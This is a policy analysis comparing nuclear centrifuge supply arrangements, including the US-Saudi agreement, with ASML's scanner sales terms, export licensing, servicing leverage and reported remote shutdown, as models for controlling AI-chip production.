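The Arms Control Association reads the plan as a departure from the guidelines, and this reading is more convincing than the case American officials could try to make for compliance. They could point out that a recipient may use "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA while its Additional Protocol is pending, and that the agency's board has to approve the bilateral agreement before it takes effect. But the exception is meant for recipients that will bring the protocol into force. The departure would not be illegal, but it would set a precedent. Nephew asks whether the United States would accept a Chinese enrichment plant in Cuba with only Chinese safeguards.

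Employing only American operators would not keep everything secret. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak during the joint study, or when the Saudi regulator and the IAEA receive details of the plant. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations broke down. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the agreement, the association says it is unclear how the United States would protect against this.

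The right of return would help little after a seizure. Another contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's discussion calls it unrealistic to expect a government that has broken the agreement to hand the items back. Returning them would mean dismantling a working plant, which requires the host's cooperation. The United States could end its nuclear trade with the kingdom and impose sanctions, and the IAEA could report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. These measures might deter a seizure, but they would not recover the centrifuges.

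The agreement does not specify which centrifuge the United States would supply. The United States could not send the type used at Eunice, because the Treaty of Washington allows it to transfer that technology only to the European parties. ETC could supply the machines itself if all four European governments agreed. An American design would not need their approval, but the best-known one, the American Centrifuge, needs regular maintenance, so American technicians would probably have to open machines on Saudi territory for as long as the plant ran.

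It is also uncertain how long the United States could prevent Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium in other ways. The text appears to commit the kingdom to American partners, and some of the Center on Global Energy Policy's contributors think this gives the United States an effective veto. But the Wall Street Journal reported that if the study rejected an American plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another supplier after ten years (Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). A plant built that way might be outside the bilateral safeguards agreement, which covers only joint activities.

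In early December 2026, the US-Saudi nuclear agreement was close to taking effect. Senators who oppose it expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement was still likely to enter into force that month, although the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

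A Saudi enrichment plant is much further off. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote after the signing that there would be "no enrichment of material". That contradicts the path laid out in the accord. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no near-term reason for enrichment in a country without a power reactor, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The study and the negotiations after it would probably run into the next administration.

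Nephew would change the terms before then. If Saudi Arabia gave up enrichment, he would accept lighter inspections and supply even its reactors as black boxes. If it insisted on enrichment, he would require either the Additional Protocol or a regional inspectorate that its neighbours could trust. He would still supply the centrifuges as a black box, but would not rely on that, because a centrifuge plant can start making weapons material at once.

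The Saudi terms also affect what the United States can ask of Iran. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to reject both the Additional Protocol and a halt to enrichment unless Saudi Arabia accepts similar standards. A regional inspectorate might make equal treatment easier, but each government would have to open its most sensitive plants to inspectors chosen partly by its rivals.

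## How far scanner sales already resemble black-box supply

ASML already sells scanners on terms that resemble black-box supply. It keeps the design, installs the machines itself and collects data from them after delivery. The main difference is that a chipmaker makes its promises mainly to ASML, and most of them protect ASML's business. For the plants at Eunice and in China, the recipient's government made promises to the supplier governments about how it would use the centrifuges.

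ASML's contracts for its newest scanners are confidential. The most detailed public example of its sales terms is *Price Quotation* (2019), which offered a refurbished stepper to Akoustis, a company in New York State that filed the document with the American securities regulator. A stepper is an older kind of lithography machine that exposes each part of the wafer in one flash instead of scanning across it. The quotation includes ASML's standard terms of sale, with separate clauses for buyers in Asia, Europe and China, so it is a fair guide to the company's ordinary practice at the time, although a large chipmaker buying EUV scanners could have negotiated different terms.

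### Licences in late 2026

The Dutch government has most control before a scanner leaves the country. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 explains that it needs export licences for EUV scanners, specific immersion DUV scanners and some other products. The Dutch rules cover three groups of scanners:

- EUV scanners. ASML has been unable to sell these to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed for a ban, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.
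- The more advanced immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i upwards. The Netherlands tightened its controls on advanced DUV machines in September 2023, after an agreement with the United States and Japan.
- Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML used to apply to the American government for licences to ship these to China, but since 2024 it has applied to the Dutch government.

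According to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, the older models can still print fairly advanced chips with repeated exposures, including the "7-nanometre" class, an industry label for a generation of chips. The United States had claimed authority over these Dutch machines because they contain American technology. When the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement, the American rules let ASML apply for a Dutch licence instead of an American one. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

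Even with a Dutch licence, ASML needs American licences to supply items of American origin to certain Chinese companies. American citizens and residents also face limits on supporting machines in China's advanced chip factories, even if the machines come from outside the United States.

The Dutch government can also withdraw a licence it has already granted. In late 2023 it partly revoked one for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). ASML's standard terms excuse it from liability if a government blocks a delivery. ASML's Chinese customers have no assurance of supply comparable to the one the Treaty of Washington gives the operators at Eunice, so they have a strong reason to look for another source.

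Licensing does little about machines that have already arrived, because a later licence requirement cannot bring them back. TechSpot reports that ASML sped up some DUV shipments before newer rules took effect, to Washington's frustration.

These rules still appeared to be in force in early December 2026, but a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further. It would cover immersion DUV scanners and support for machines already in China, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. ASML's sales in China totaled about €9.5 billion in 2025, 29 percent of its revenue.

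The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to discuss it and came away mainly irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Later that month Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that the bill could slip into the new year.

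For scanners, the Dutch and American governments appear to have no equivalent of ETC's four-government committee, so each can change its rules alone and then press the other to follow. A recipient of scanners therefore has to deal with two governments' policies, which may conflict.

### From the factory to the first wafer

The design of a scanner is spread across more companies than that of a centrifuge. Under its agreement with Carl Zeiss SMT, the part of Zeiss that makes the optics, ASML acts as system integrator and Zeiss as sub-system supplier, and the two remain independent. Other suppliers also design some of the components they sell to ASML. As a result, it is harder for a thief to get the whole design from one place, but ASML also cannot protect the whole design by itself.

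Scanner manufacturing is also more spread out than centrifuge manufacturing. ETC makes its centrifuges for Eunice at Almelo, whereas ASML has manufacturing sites in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, whose work ranges from making subassemblies to final assembly and testing. Several of these places also have large chipmakers that buy scanners, so some manufacturing knowledge is already on recipients' territory. Strict black-box supply would keep that knowledge out of their territory.

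Under the standard terms, a machine reaches the customer in this order:

1. ASML tests the machine at its factory. The customer may attend at its own expense, and ASML gives it written results before shipping.
2. The customer prepares the site, lets ASML's employees inspect it, and moves the machine with equipment that ASML has approved.
3. ASML unpacks and installs the machine, with help from the customer's staff.
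4. ASML tests the machine again on site. The customer may attend this test as well.
5. The customer accepts the machine, usually because it has passed the second test. Acceptance also takes effect if the customer starts using the machine early, or 90 days after shipment if ASML is not to blame for a delay.

The rule on early use shows that acceptance is mainly about payment. The terms do not forbid a customer from starting production before the final test, but doing so counts as acceptance and makes the last 10 percent of the price due. If a supplier state wanted acceptance to serve as a checkpoint, for example to confirm the machine's location, the contract would have to prohibit using the machine before acceptance.

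In recent years ASML has also done some final testing at certain customers' sites instead of its own factories, to deliver machines faster. Like assembling centrifuges at Eunice, this moves skilled work onto the recipient's territory, where the customer's staff may see more of the machine.

ASML keeps every part it removes during installation, upgrades and warranty repairs. This has a commercial purpose, since ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories. The practice also keeps worn parts from piling up at the customer's site, where someone could take them apart.

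The customer receives the manuals listed in its quotation and may copy them only for internal use. The warranty on the optics requires the customer to follow ASML's maintenance manuals, so some of the manuals supplied explain maintenance. ASML acknowledges in its annual report that customers may service machines themselves or hire another company to do it. Customers can therefore hold much of the "maintaining" layer of know-how, while ASML and its suppliers keep most of the knowledge needed for design and manufacture.

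### What ASML keeps after the sale

A customer in Asia or Europe owns the machine outright once it has paid. Until then ASML keeps the title, but under the terms it can use that title only to recover the machine if the customer fails to pay. In the United States, ASML has a similar right as a secured creditor. Neither arrangement lets ASML take back a machine because the customer has used it for a forbidden purpose.

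ASML still owns the software. The customer gets a licence to use it at one site, to operate the machine for its "intended purposes", and cannot transfer the licence without ASML's written consent. ASML can revoke the licence only if the customer defaults on its obligations. According to the quotation, the customer cannot lawfully use the machine without this licence, so ASML keeps some legal control over a machine it no longer owns.

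The terms also forbid customers to decompile or reverse engineer the software, because it contains trade secrets, but they have no equivalent ban on taking the machine apart to study it. A separate confidentiality agreement between ASML and Akoustis, which is not public, may cover this. If it doesn't, a customer that dismantled its machine would risk losing the warranty but would not necessarily break the contract. By contrast, the 2007 protocol between Russia and China expressly bans unauthorised reproduction of the centrifuges and their components.

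ASML has a stronger right to information than any centrifuge supplier is known to have. The customer agrees to let ASML collect data from the machine remotely and automatically for as long as it owns or operates the machine. The data may include:

- how the customer uses the machine
- the settings of the machine and the manufacturing process
- conditions around the machine
- its connections to other equipment.

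At Eunice, the United States withholds data that would be new to Urenco, whereas ASML's customers let ASML see data that could be entirely new to it, including data about unexpected failures.

But ASML promises to use the data only for support, maintenance, recommendations and improving its products, and it has to keep the data confidential. The permitted uses do not include checking whether a chipmaker is obeying a treaty, so a supplier state could not simply rely on the existing arrangement. Even if the state could use the data, exposure settings might suggest which generation of chip a factory is making, but they would not identify the buyer or prove that the chips were for AI.

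### Resale and relocation

Akoustis's contract with ASML bars it from sending its machine, software or technical data to another country unless American law allows it and ASML agrees in writing. This gives ASML a contractual version of the supplier state's right to consent to retransfer. Akoustis is an American buyer, and ASML's contracts with Chinese customers may word the restriction differently.

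Under the terms, a customer that has paid for a scanner can resell the hardware within the United States without ASML's consent. But the software licence is valid only for the original customer and site, so the new owner would need a new one, as would the customer if it moved the machine to another of its own factories. ASML can therefore refuse to license the machine at its new location, although a buyer willing to break the law might run it anyway.

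The Dutch government has less direct control at this stage. European export law mainly covers goods leaving the European Union, so the government would depend on conditions attached to the original licence to control a later sale between two countries outside it. American law also applies to some re-exports between foreign countries. If a Chinese owner sold a scanner to another company in China, the sale would be neither an export nor a re-export.

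EUV scanners are easier to keep track of partly because of their size. Each one weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly as big as a school bus, and ASML maintains that customers cannot move one without its help. Older machines are harder to track because other companies can service them and there is a market for used ones, including the stepper that ASML offered to Akoustis.

### Comparison with the centrifuge plants

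The scanner column follows ASML's standard terms and its annual report.

| Matter | Centrifuges at Eunice | Russian centrifuges in China | ASML scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the design | ETC | Russia's state nuclear industry | ASML and suppliers such as Zeiss |
| Who installs | ETC's technicians supervise | Unclear; Chinese companies built the plants with Russian help | ASML, with the customer's staff assisting |
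| Promised use, and to whom | The United States promises three European governments peaceful, non-explosive use | China promises Russia no military use | The buyer promises ASML to obey export law and use the software for its intended purposes |
| Consent to resale or transfer | The technology may go only to the treaty's European parties | Russia must consent in writing before anything leaves China | ASML must consent to re-export and to any transfer of software; governments may also require licences |
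| Data returned to the maker | Records that contain nothing new to the supplier | Unclear; Russian specialists have a right to visit | Remote data on the machine and its use |
| Duties that outlast the contract | Peaceful use, safeguards, transfer limits and secrecy, while the technology or equipment remains | Unclear | Data collection while the customer owns or operates the machine; limits on the software; export law |

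ASML's position compares well with that of the centrifuge suppliers, because it installs the machines and its data rights have no fixed end date. But as a company, it can enforce these rights only through commercial pressure or in court. Under its standard terms, Dutch law governs sales outside the United States, and disputes go to the court in Rotterdam. A judgment from that court would be of little use against a customer whose own government had ordered it to break the contract.

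The peaceful-use undertaking in the Treaty of Washington covers enriched uranium after it leaves the Eunice plant, but ASML's standard terms contain nothing similar for chips. A chipmaker can sell the chips it makes to anyone, subject to any export controls that apply to them.

### What recipient governments have promised

No known intergovernmental agreement requires a state that receives ASML's scanners to limit their use, admit inspectors or ask for Dutch consent before passing them on. Before the Dutch controls of 2023, supplier states agreed on what they would withhold from China, but China made no commitments in that agreement.

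European licensing rules provide for end-use statements, in which the buyer declares what it will do with the goods. Such a statement usually binds the company that signs it, not its country's government. If China ordered a chipmaker to print military chips on a Dutch scanner, the company might break its promise, but China would not have broken any agreement with the Netherlands.

Governments may have made confidential agreements, but one with China seems unlikely, because American officials accused ASML of bad faith in 2026 without publicly claiming that China had broken a promise. The Dutch government may have felt no need to ask allies such as South Korea for an agreement. But the European governments asked even the United States, a close ally with its own nuclear weapons, for a detailed undertaking before Urenco could build a plant there.

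The lack of a government promise matters most for a state that may later become hostile. A state that has scanners but has made no promise has no agreement to withdraw from. A treaty on AI chips would have to get its first promises from such states after they had received the machines, when the supplier had less to offer in return.

### Sales to a military-linked group and a quantum institute

Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* describes two sales, reported by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, that raise the question of how much ASML and the Dutch government know about end use. The first was a machine component sold to a division of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company that makes equipment for rockets and drones and reportedly produces chips for military use. The second was a complete DUV machine for the Shenzhen International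 Quantum Academy. The Dutch military intelligence service had warned about China's development of quantum technology.

ASML would not discuss individual customers. It said that what it had transferred to China was old technology that could not make the most advanced chips, and that the goods did not need licences. The foreign ministry agreed with ASML's legal position, saying that a lithography machine has a great many parts and that not all of them are strategic. But experts who spoke to NOS considered the parts in question essential for running certain machines and thought the government should consider controlling them.

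The argument was mostly about whether the rules were strict enough. Nobody showed that ASML had broken them, and neither side produced evidence of what the buyers did with the equipment. CETC's military work is a good reason for concern, but it does not prove that this component went into a military production line. It is also unclear which DUV model the institute received. Tom's Hardware mentions a resolution of about 38 nanometres, which is the limit for immersion scanners, and the Netherlands now requires licences for immersion models from the NXT:1970i upwards. If the machine needed no licence, it was probably a less capable model or shipped before the rules applied to it.

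ASML also argued that a supplier cannot assess whether a Chinese chipmaker should be under export controls, and that governments are responsible for national security. This is reasonable up to a point, since data from a machine can show that it is printing wafers every day but not whether the chips will go into a phone or a missile. But ASML knows who its direct customer is, and CETC's links to the military are public knowledge. In cases like this, deciding who has to act on the information is harder than finding it.

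Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, told NOS that the Dutch government had no control over these exports of parts. She suggested extending export controls to them, without necessarily banning them. A catch-all provision in European law does let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it tells the exporter that the item may have a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, but the government must first learn of the sale. A licence requirement for parts would alert it to such sales automatically.

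It is unclear whether the Dutch government has since extended its controls to such parts. Under terms like those in Russia's 1992 agreement with China, the government could at least have asked whether the equipment was serving a military purpose and sent specialists to check. The scanners were sold without any promise about their use that the government could invoke, or any right for it to visit.

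### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

The second case concerns a scanner's location. In spring 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked to ASML's senior executives about the possibility that an EUV scanner was operating in China, and Bloomberg reported the talks in June. No buyer has ever had permission to use an EUV scanner there, so a confirmed case would be among the most serious known breaches of the controls on chip technology.

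The American government has not published any evidence. Gore-Langton reports that the commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's request for proof. Senior officials spoke anonymously of indications that ASML had acted in bad faith. They alleged that specialised transport equipment and other components for EUV machines had gone to Chinese customers, but they would not provide records, which they considered too sensitive. According to TechSpot, they also did not say they had proof of a complete machine in China.

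After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington that counted 314 EUV machines in use around the world and 26 that customers or ASML had taken out of service, none of them in China. In the document, ASML also said that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and that customers cannot move one without its specialised handling procedures. ASML publicly denied having shipped to China an EUV machine or any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

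On the public evidence, ASML's account is much more convincing. A chipmaker would have to divert a 180-tonne machine, disconnect it without explanation, reassemble it in China and keep it running without the usual engineers. It would also have to hide this from a manufacturer that makes few of these machines and services them constantly. Evidence the officials have kept secret could change this assessment, but they were unwilling to say they had proof, which suggests that their evidence was weaker than the accusation implied.

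These figures come from ASML itself. The company can tell when a connected machine stops transmitting, but it cannot monitor one that its owner has permanently switched off. The 26 decommissioned machines, about 8 percent of the total, therefore most need an independent check. An inspector could compare their serial numbers with ASML's production records and ask to see each machine, or proof that it was dismantled and its main modules accounted for.

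The dispute over parts is harder to settle because ASML's denial covers items specially designed for EUV machines, and some equipment may be useful for both EUV and DUV machines. An American official could consider a transport frame or a vacuum component EUV-related while ASML considers it ordinary. Without a list of the disputed items, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides disagree about what ASML shipped or about how to classify it.

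Complete EUV scanners are much easier to count than centrifuges. There are about 340 of them, compared with more than half a million Russian centrifuges in China, and each is too large to carry out of a building unnoticed. Inspectors could visit every scanner and confirm its location, but they would not learn which chips it had printed since the last visit.

By early December 2026 the American government had apparently released no proof that an EUV machine was in China, and ASML had published no independent audit of its count. The United States has no right to an inspection that would settle the matter. If it suspected that centrifuges were missing from the enrichment plant at Hanzhong, it could at least ask the IAEA what its inspectors had seen. No international body inspects scanners, so governments must decide whether to believe an intelligence claim they cannot examine or a company with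 a commercial interest in the answer.

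## Using service, spare parts and remote shutdown to enforce conditions

A chipmaker still depends on ASML after buying a scanner, because the machine needs constant maintenance and a steady supply of parts. A supplier state could enforce its conditions by forbidding ASML to service the scanners of any recipient that broke them. The effect would depend on how soon the scanners failed without service and on whether anyone else could repair them.

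### What a scanner needs to keep running

ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, station full-time engineers at their customers' factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The engineers do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace worn parts.

Calibration matters because a scanner works within very narrow tolerances. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, explain that small deviations in alignment, temperature or vibration lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. These losses multiply from one exposure to the next. If a chip needs n critical exposures and each leaves a fraction p of the chips undamaged, then, assuming the errors are independent,

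yield = pⁿ

Suppose that each exposure on a well-kept scanner spoils 0.5 percent of the chips, and that poor calibration raises this to 2 percent. The yield of a simple chip with 10 critical exposures falls from 95 to 82 percent. For an advanced chip with 40, it falls from 82 to 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but a factory without proper service would probably lose the ability to make advanced chips first, because their losses build up over more exposures. This would suit a treaty that limits AI chips but not simpler ones.

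Spare parts are harder to replace than labour. In an EUV scanner, tin from the light source gradually contaminates the collector mirror, which gathers the light. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* gives the mirror's life as about a year. DUV scanners have no such mirror, but their lasers wear out.

| What the scanner needs | Who usually provides it | Who else might |
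|---|---|---|
| Calibration and routine maintenance | ASML's engineers at the factory | The chipmaker's staff, or engineers who have left ASML |
| Lasers for DUV scanners | Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan | Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company |
| Collector mirrors for EUV scanners | ASML | No known alternative |
| Software updates | ASML | No known alternative, though the installed version may keep working |
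| Specialised repairs | ASML's engineers, some of whom travel from abroad | Uncertain |

ASML hires most of its field engineers in China locally, and equipment makers often use subcontractors too. ChinaTalk expects that if ASML left, many of these people would stay and service the same machines for higher pay. ASML also offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customer's staff do part of the routine work.

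Each local engineer the maker trains weakens the supplier state's control over the machines. To keep that control, the state could require that only staff based at home do certain repairs. Machines would then stand idle for longer until an engineer arrived, and customers would probably resist paying for the extra downtime.

### How quickly output would fall

Published estimates of how soon a loss of service would affect China's advanced factories are rough. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within a year, although it does not expect the factories to come to a sudden halt. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months before yields deteriorate, without naming a source for the figure. Deteriorating yields would be less severe than inoperable tools, since a factory with poor yields can still produce chips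 at a higher cost.

EUV machines would probably fail sooner. In May 2024, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts (*Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, Bangkok Post). The article gives no timeframe.

A chipmaker that expected a cut-off could also store parts or dismantle some scanners to repair others. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. Unused scanners would be a good source of spare parts, although lasers and other parts that wear out would still run short.

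A supplier state should therefore expect a cut-off to take about a year to seriously reduce the output of advanced chips, and longer if the recipient had prepared. In the meantime, the recipient could keep printing forbidden chips, which would stay useful for several years. Withdrawing service would limit how long a violation could continue but do little to stop the first batch.

### Centrifuges without their maker

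The same pressure would be much weaker against a centrifuge plant. Russia expected its sixth-generation machines to run for 30 years, and the first ones at Hanzhong have been there since 1997. The oldest cascades at Eunice date from 2010, and Urenco does not plan to start refurbishing them until 2027.

The maker was available throughout in both places, so these figures show how durable the machines are, not how a plant would run without its maker. No Urenco or Russian plant is known to have lost its maker's support. But operators themselves already maintain most of the pumps and valves around the centrifuges, and the centrifuges rarely need attention, so either type of plant could probably run for a decade or more without its supplier.

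A supplier would gain little by refusing to replace centrifuges and waiting for them to fail. If a plant like Lanzhou started with 200,000 centrifuges and lost 1 percent of them each year, about 181,000 would still be running after ten years. The plant could still produce about 450,000 SWU a year, enough for about 45 of Holdren's simple bombs. The 1 percent failure rate is an assumption, but even a rate several times higher would leave far more capacity than a bomb programme needs.

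Unlike most centrifuges, the American Centrifuge needs regular maintenance. At a plant in Saudi Arabia, this would give American technicians more influence than Russia has at Hanzhong. But the maintenance that gives a supplier leverage also exposes the design, for scanners as well as centrifuges.

### Withdrawals of service since 2018

The best-known case of suppliers withdrawing support is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was preparing to mass-produce memory chips. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to it. American equipment makers pulled out their engineers, and the company's production plans collapsed within months.

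The Jinhua case is strong evidence that a new factory cannot easily start up without its suppliers, but weaker evidence about established factories, because Jinhua was still installing and adjusting its equipment. Its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, also suspended their joint work at about the same time, so the loss of service was not the only cause.

The case also shows the risk of acting on a disputed accusation. American prosecutors charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from the chipmaker Micron, and a judge acquitted the company in February 2024. The export restrictions were legally based on national security and did not depend on a conviction, but Jinhua had lost more than five years by the time the court ruled.

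In October 2022, the United States restricted the support that American companies and citizens could give to advanced chip production in China, including at factories that were already running. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules.

YMTC kept making memory chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor, according to Bloomberg's analysis, was made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. Chinese factories now also use DUV scanners to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, though IO+ notes that the repeated exposures this requires raise costs and lower yields.

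It is unclear who took over the American companies' work in each factory. Local engineers and unauthorised sellers of parts probably did some of it. ChinaTalk describes such sellers as common in the chip industry, where a leaked design can let another company make a part. It also says that Chinese etching and deposition tools, which remove and add material on the wafer, are at or near the level that advanced chips require.

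China's position in lithography is much weaker, and ASML never fully withdrew. Dutch and Japanese companies continued to service advanced Chinese factories after their American competitors had to stop. These factories have therefore survived only a partial withdrawal since 2022, and it is unknown whether they could survive without ASML. According to ChinaTalk, losing the scanners themselves might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

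Russia may offer a closer parallel for old machines. In September 2024, two Dutch members of parliament asked the government about a press report that Russians were making chips for weapons on old ASML equipment. According to their question, at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had entered Russia since the war in Ukraine began (Van der Burg and Kamminga, 2024, *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga (beiden VVD)*). That number comes from the press report, not from the government. If it is roughly right, small shipments of parts can keep some older scanners running despite sanctions. EUV parts would be harder to get this way, since far fewer companies make or own them.

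### Dutch control over servicing

The Dutch government controls scanner servicing by requiring licences for what engineers need to do it. In Dassen and Klever (2024), *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, a parliamentary exchange, the trade minister explained that the licence requirement of September 2023 covers specially designed parts, software and technology as well as complete machines. A year later the government extended the requirement to older immersion scanners and their parts.

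The minister stressed that a licence requirement is not a ban. Officials assess each application according to the goods, the declared use and the user, so they can refuse a part to one factory and approve it for another. They can also resume supplies if the recipient corrects a violation. Case-by-case licensing would be more useful than a general ban to a supplier state that wanted to respond in proportion to a violation.

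The control probably has a gap, because it applies to exports. An engineer who already lives in China and uses tools and parts there may not need to export anything. The government could still refuse new parts and software, but the refusal might not have much effect until local stocks ran out.

Washington has pressed the Netherlands to go further since at least April 2024, when the Biden administration reportedly asked it to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China before the Dutch controls (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). That August, Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected the Dutch government to let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (Van Gerven, 2024) adds that Washington had reportedly threatened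 to stop the maintenance unilaterally if the Netherlands and Japan refused.

The Netherlands still allowed ASML to service machines in Chinese factories in 2026, so servicing evidently did not stop completely. The government may have refused some licences, but it does not publish its decisions about individual companies.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress on 2 April 2026, would turn this pressure into law. It would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners throughout China and restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. Asia Times reports that the bill exempts factories controlled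 by the United States or its allies from the ban on sales and servicing.

If allies did not adopt matching rules within 150 days, the United States could apply its own through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. A company that disobeyed could face fines or lose access to that technology.

The bill's wording on servicing has varied. In June the Dutch trade minister read the text as requiring a licence for maintenance, with officials expected to refuse most applications (Sjoerdsma, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment, dated the following day, that applies this presumption of denial to exports but calls only for allies to impose "a licensing requirement" for servicing. The Netherlands might comply with that version by keeping a system much like its present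 one and deciding each case on its merits.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. But the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad and has said it may have to wait, IO+ reports. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

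A supplier coalition can fail if one member tries to command the others, as a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline showed. ChinaTalk recounts that the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. The Dutch government shares some American security concerns today but objects to American law governing Dutch exports. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would break the alliance, because it follows years of negotiation and would be less of a surprise.

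**Conflicting laws.** According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that let it heavily penalise a foreign company for breaking a contract because of another country's sanctions. Sjoerdsma told parliament that China had also announced a list of organisations and individuals that help carry out such foreign laws. ASML could break Chinese law by withdrawing its engineers and American law by leaving them in place. A supplier state could avoid much of this conflict if the recipient state agreed in advance to the conditions for suspending service.

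Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers would respond to a service ban by taking apart, modifying and copying the scanners they own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China will use the machines to build its own industry in any case. He is probably right that continued service would not make China give up that aim, but a ban would make the work more urgent and give Chinese factories less reason to protect their relationship with ASML.

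The threat to withdraw service is most useful before the supplier carries it out. A recipient that survived a cut-off would have learned to maintain its own machines, and the supplier could not use the same threat again. Repeated threats over unrelated disputes could have a similar effect, since the recipient would start looking for substitutes even while it kept its promises. The Treaty of Cardiff's guarantee of supply reduces this danger for centrifuges, but ASML's customers in China have no equivalent guarantee.

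### The reported shutdown of machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post also ran the story, as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. The many later versions mostly repeat Bloomberg's account and do not independently confirm it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
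| ASML can remotely force EUV machines to shut down | Anonymous sources told Bloomberg; ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment |
| ASML assured the Dutch government that it could do this | Two anonymous sources told Bloomberg |
| The Netherlands simulated an invasion to assess the risks | The same two sources |
| TSMC's factories would not work after an invasion | TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN so, but did not mention a remote shutdown |
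| ASML's machines need a great deal of maintenance | ASML confirmed this |
| ASML can detect when an EUV machine loses its connection | ASML stated this in its 2026 document about the location of its machines |

ASML declined to discuss a "kill switch" with The Register, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Bloomberg's report of one is plausible because it had several sources and none of the organisations involved denied it, but a treaty would need stronger evidence. A government that wanted to rely on remote shutdown would need ASML to demonstrate it, including on a machine whose owner had cut the connection.

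Liu's remark does not settle the matter either, because a factory under invasion could stop if its staff fled or if it could no longer obtain parts and chemicals.

Even if Bloomberg's account is accurate, it describes an easier case than a treaty would face. TSMC would presumably want its machines disabled if an invader took them, and could help to do it. Under a treaty, the shutdown would have to work against the machine's owner, who would want to prevent it. The account also covers only EUV machines. China's advanced factories use DUV machines, and Bloomberg's sources did not say that ASML could disable those.

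Remote shutdown would act much faster than withdrawing parts, so a mistake would do more harm. A service ban takes months to have its full effect, which gives governments time to discover that an accusation was wrong. After a sudden shutdown, the factory would lose production before they discovered the error. About 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a false command to the machines there could interrupt much of the supply.

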